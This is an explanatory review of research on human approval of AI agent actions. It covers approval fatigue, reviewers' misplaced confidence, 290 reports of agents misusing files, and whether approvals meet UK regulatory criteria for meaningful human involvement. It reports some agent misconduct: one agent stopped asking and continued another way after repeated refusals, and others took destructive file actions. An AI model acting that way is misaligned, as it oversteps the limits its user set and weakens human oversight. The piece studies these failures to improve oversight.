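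Many of them focus on requests that look risky. About 77% check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. These habits would help with the lounge pass, but not with the invoice email, which is expected and fits the task.

About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. The reversals in Yan's experiment suggest that such answers may not predict what people will do, although Yan's participants were not software practitioners and the data was not real.

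A third of respondents admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another described reading nothing when work was due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. This is a problem for Yan's proposal to turn repeated approvals into rules, because a tired user may confirm the proposed rule just as automatically.

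A refusal can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether to refuse only one action, such as opening a password file, or everything that requires the password.

Reviewers' confidence is also poor evidence that they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that automatic checks missed. Participants missed 43 of 71 defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Yan's participants likewise felt in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. Time was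 more informative in *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They were reviewing finished code, so their miss rate can't be applied to approval prompts.

### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Surveys and experiments don't show how approvals fail in actual use. The incidents and exploits in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* are part of a collection of 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, which also includes weaknesses with no demonstrated harm yet. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information. At least six involved both.

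The paper gives "python3 setup.py" as an example of an uninformative prompt. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A user who gets hundreds of prompts like this has little reason to keep reading them, so uninformative prompts may also have led some of the 80 users to switch prompts off.

These reports are better evidence of how approvals fail than of how often they fail, and the counts don't show how dangerous it is to work without prompts. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong. 80 reports would be unsurprising if 80% of all sessions ran without prompts, but alarming if only 5% did. An AI agent also did the labelling, though the researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and later reviewed its work.

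The paper proposes moving most of the review to the end of a task. The agent's changes to files stay in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user can see which files a command changed before deciding. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still accept or reject the changes. This doesn't help once an email has been sent or the agent has read a password, so the system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

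### Do these reviewers meet the legal test?

The British regulator's draft criteria require a reviewer who understands the system and can change the outcome. Most actions in these experiments are not significant decisions about people, so the law on automated decisions would not apply to them, but the criteria are useful for judging the approval prompts.

Hossain and colleagues' participants could refuse any request with a click, so they had the power to change the outcome, but with the short description they lacked the information to use it well. A reviewer of the invoice email could take an active part, as the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires, and still have no way of knowing what the file contained. Participants answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description, 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the combined consequence. An organisation could test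 its own reviewers' understanding directly by asking them similar questions.

Yan's participants had clear descriptions and could refuse, so many of their approvals might count as meaningful even when they contradicted an earlier answer. Relying on such approvals may be acceptable when a user risks only her own $25. It is less reassuring when the agent proposes to reject a tenant, because the tenant needs the reviewer to consider her case, and a reviewer can willingly approve the rejection without doing so.

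The decision times also help to test a company's claims about its reviewers. With the combined consequence, the volunteers took a median of 33.2 seconds, which is about 108 decisions an hour without a break. A company that expects 200 an hour allows 18 seconds for each. The volunteers spent about that long on requests with the short description, and they approved more than half of the unsafe ones.
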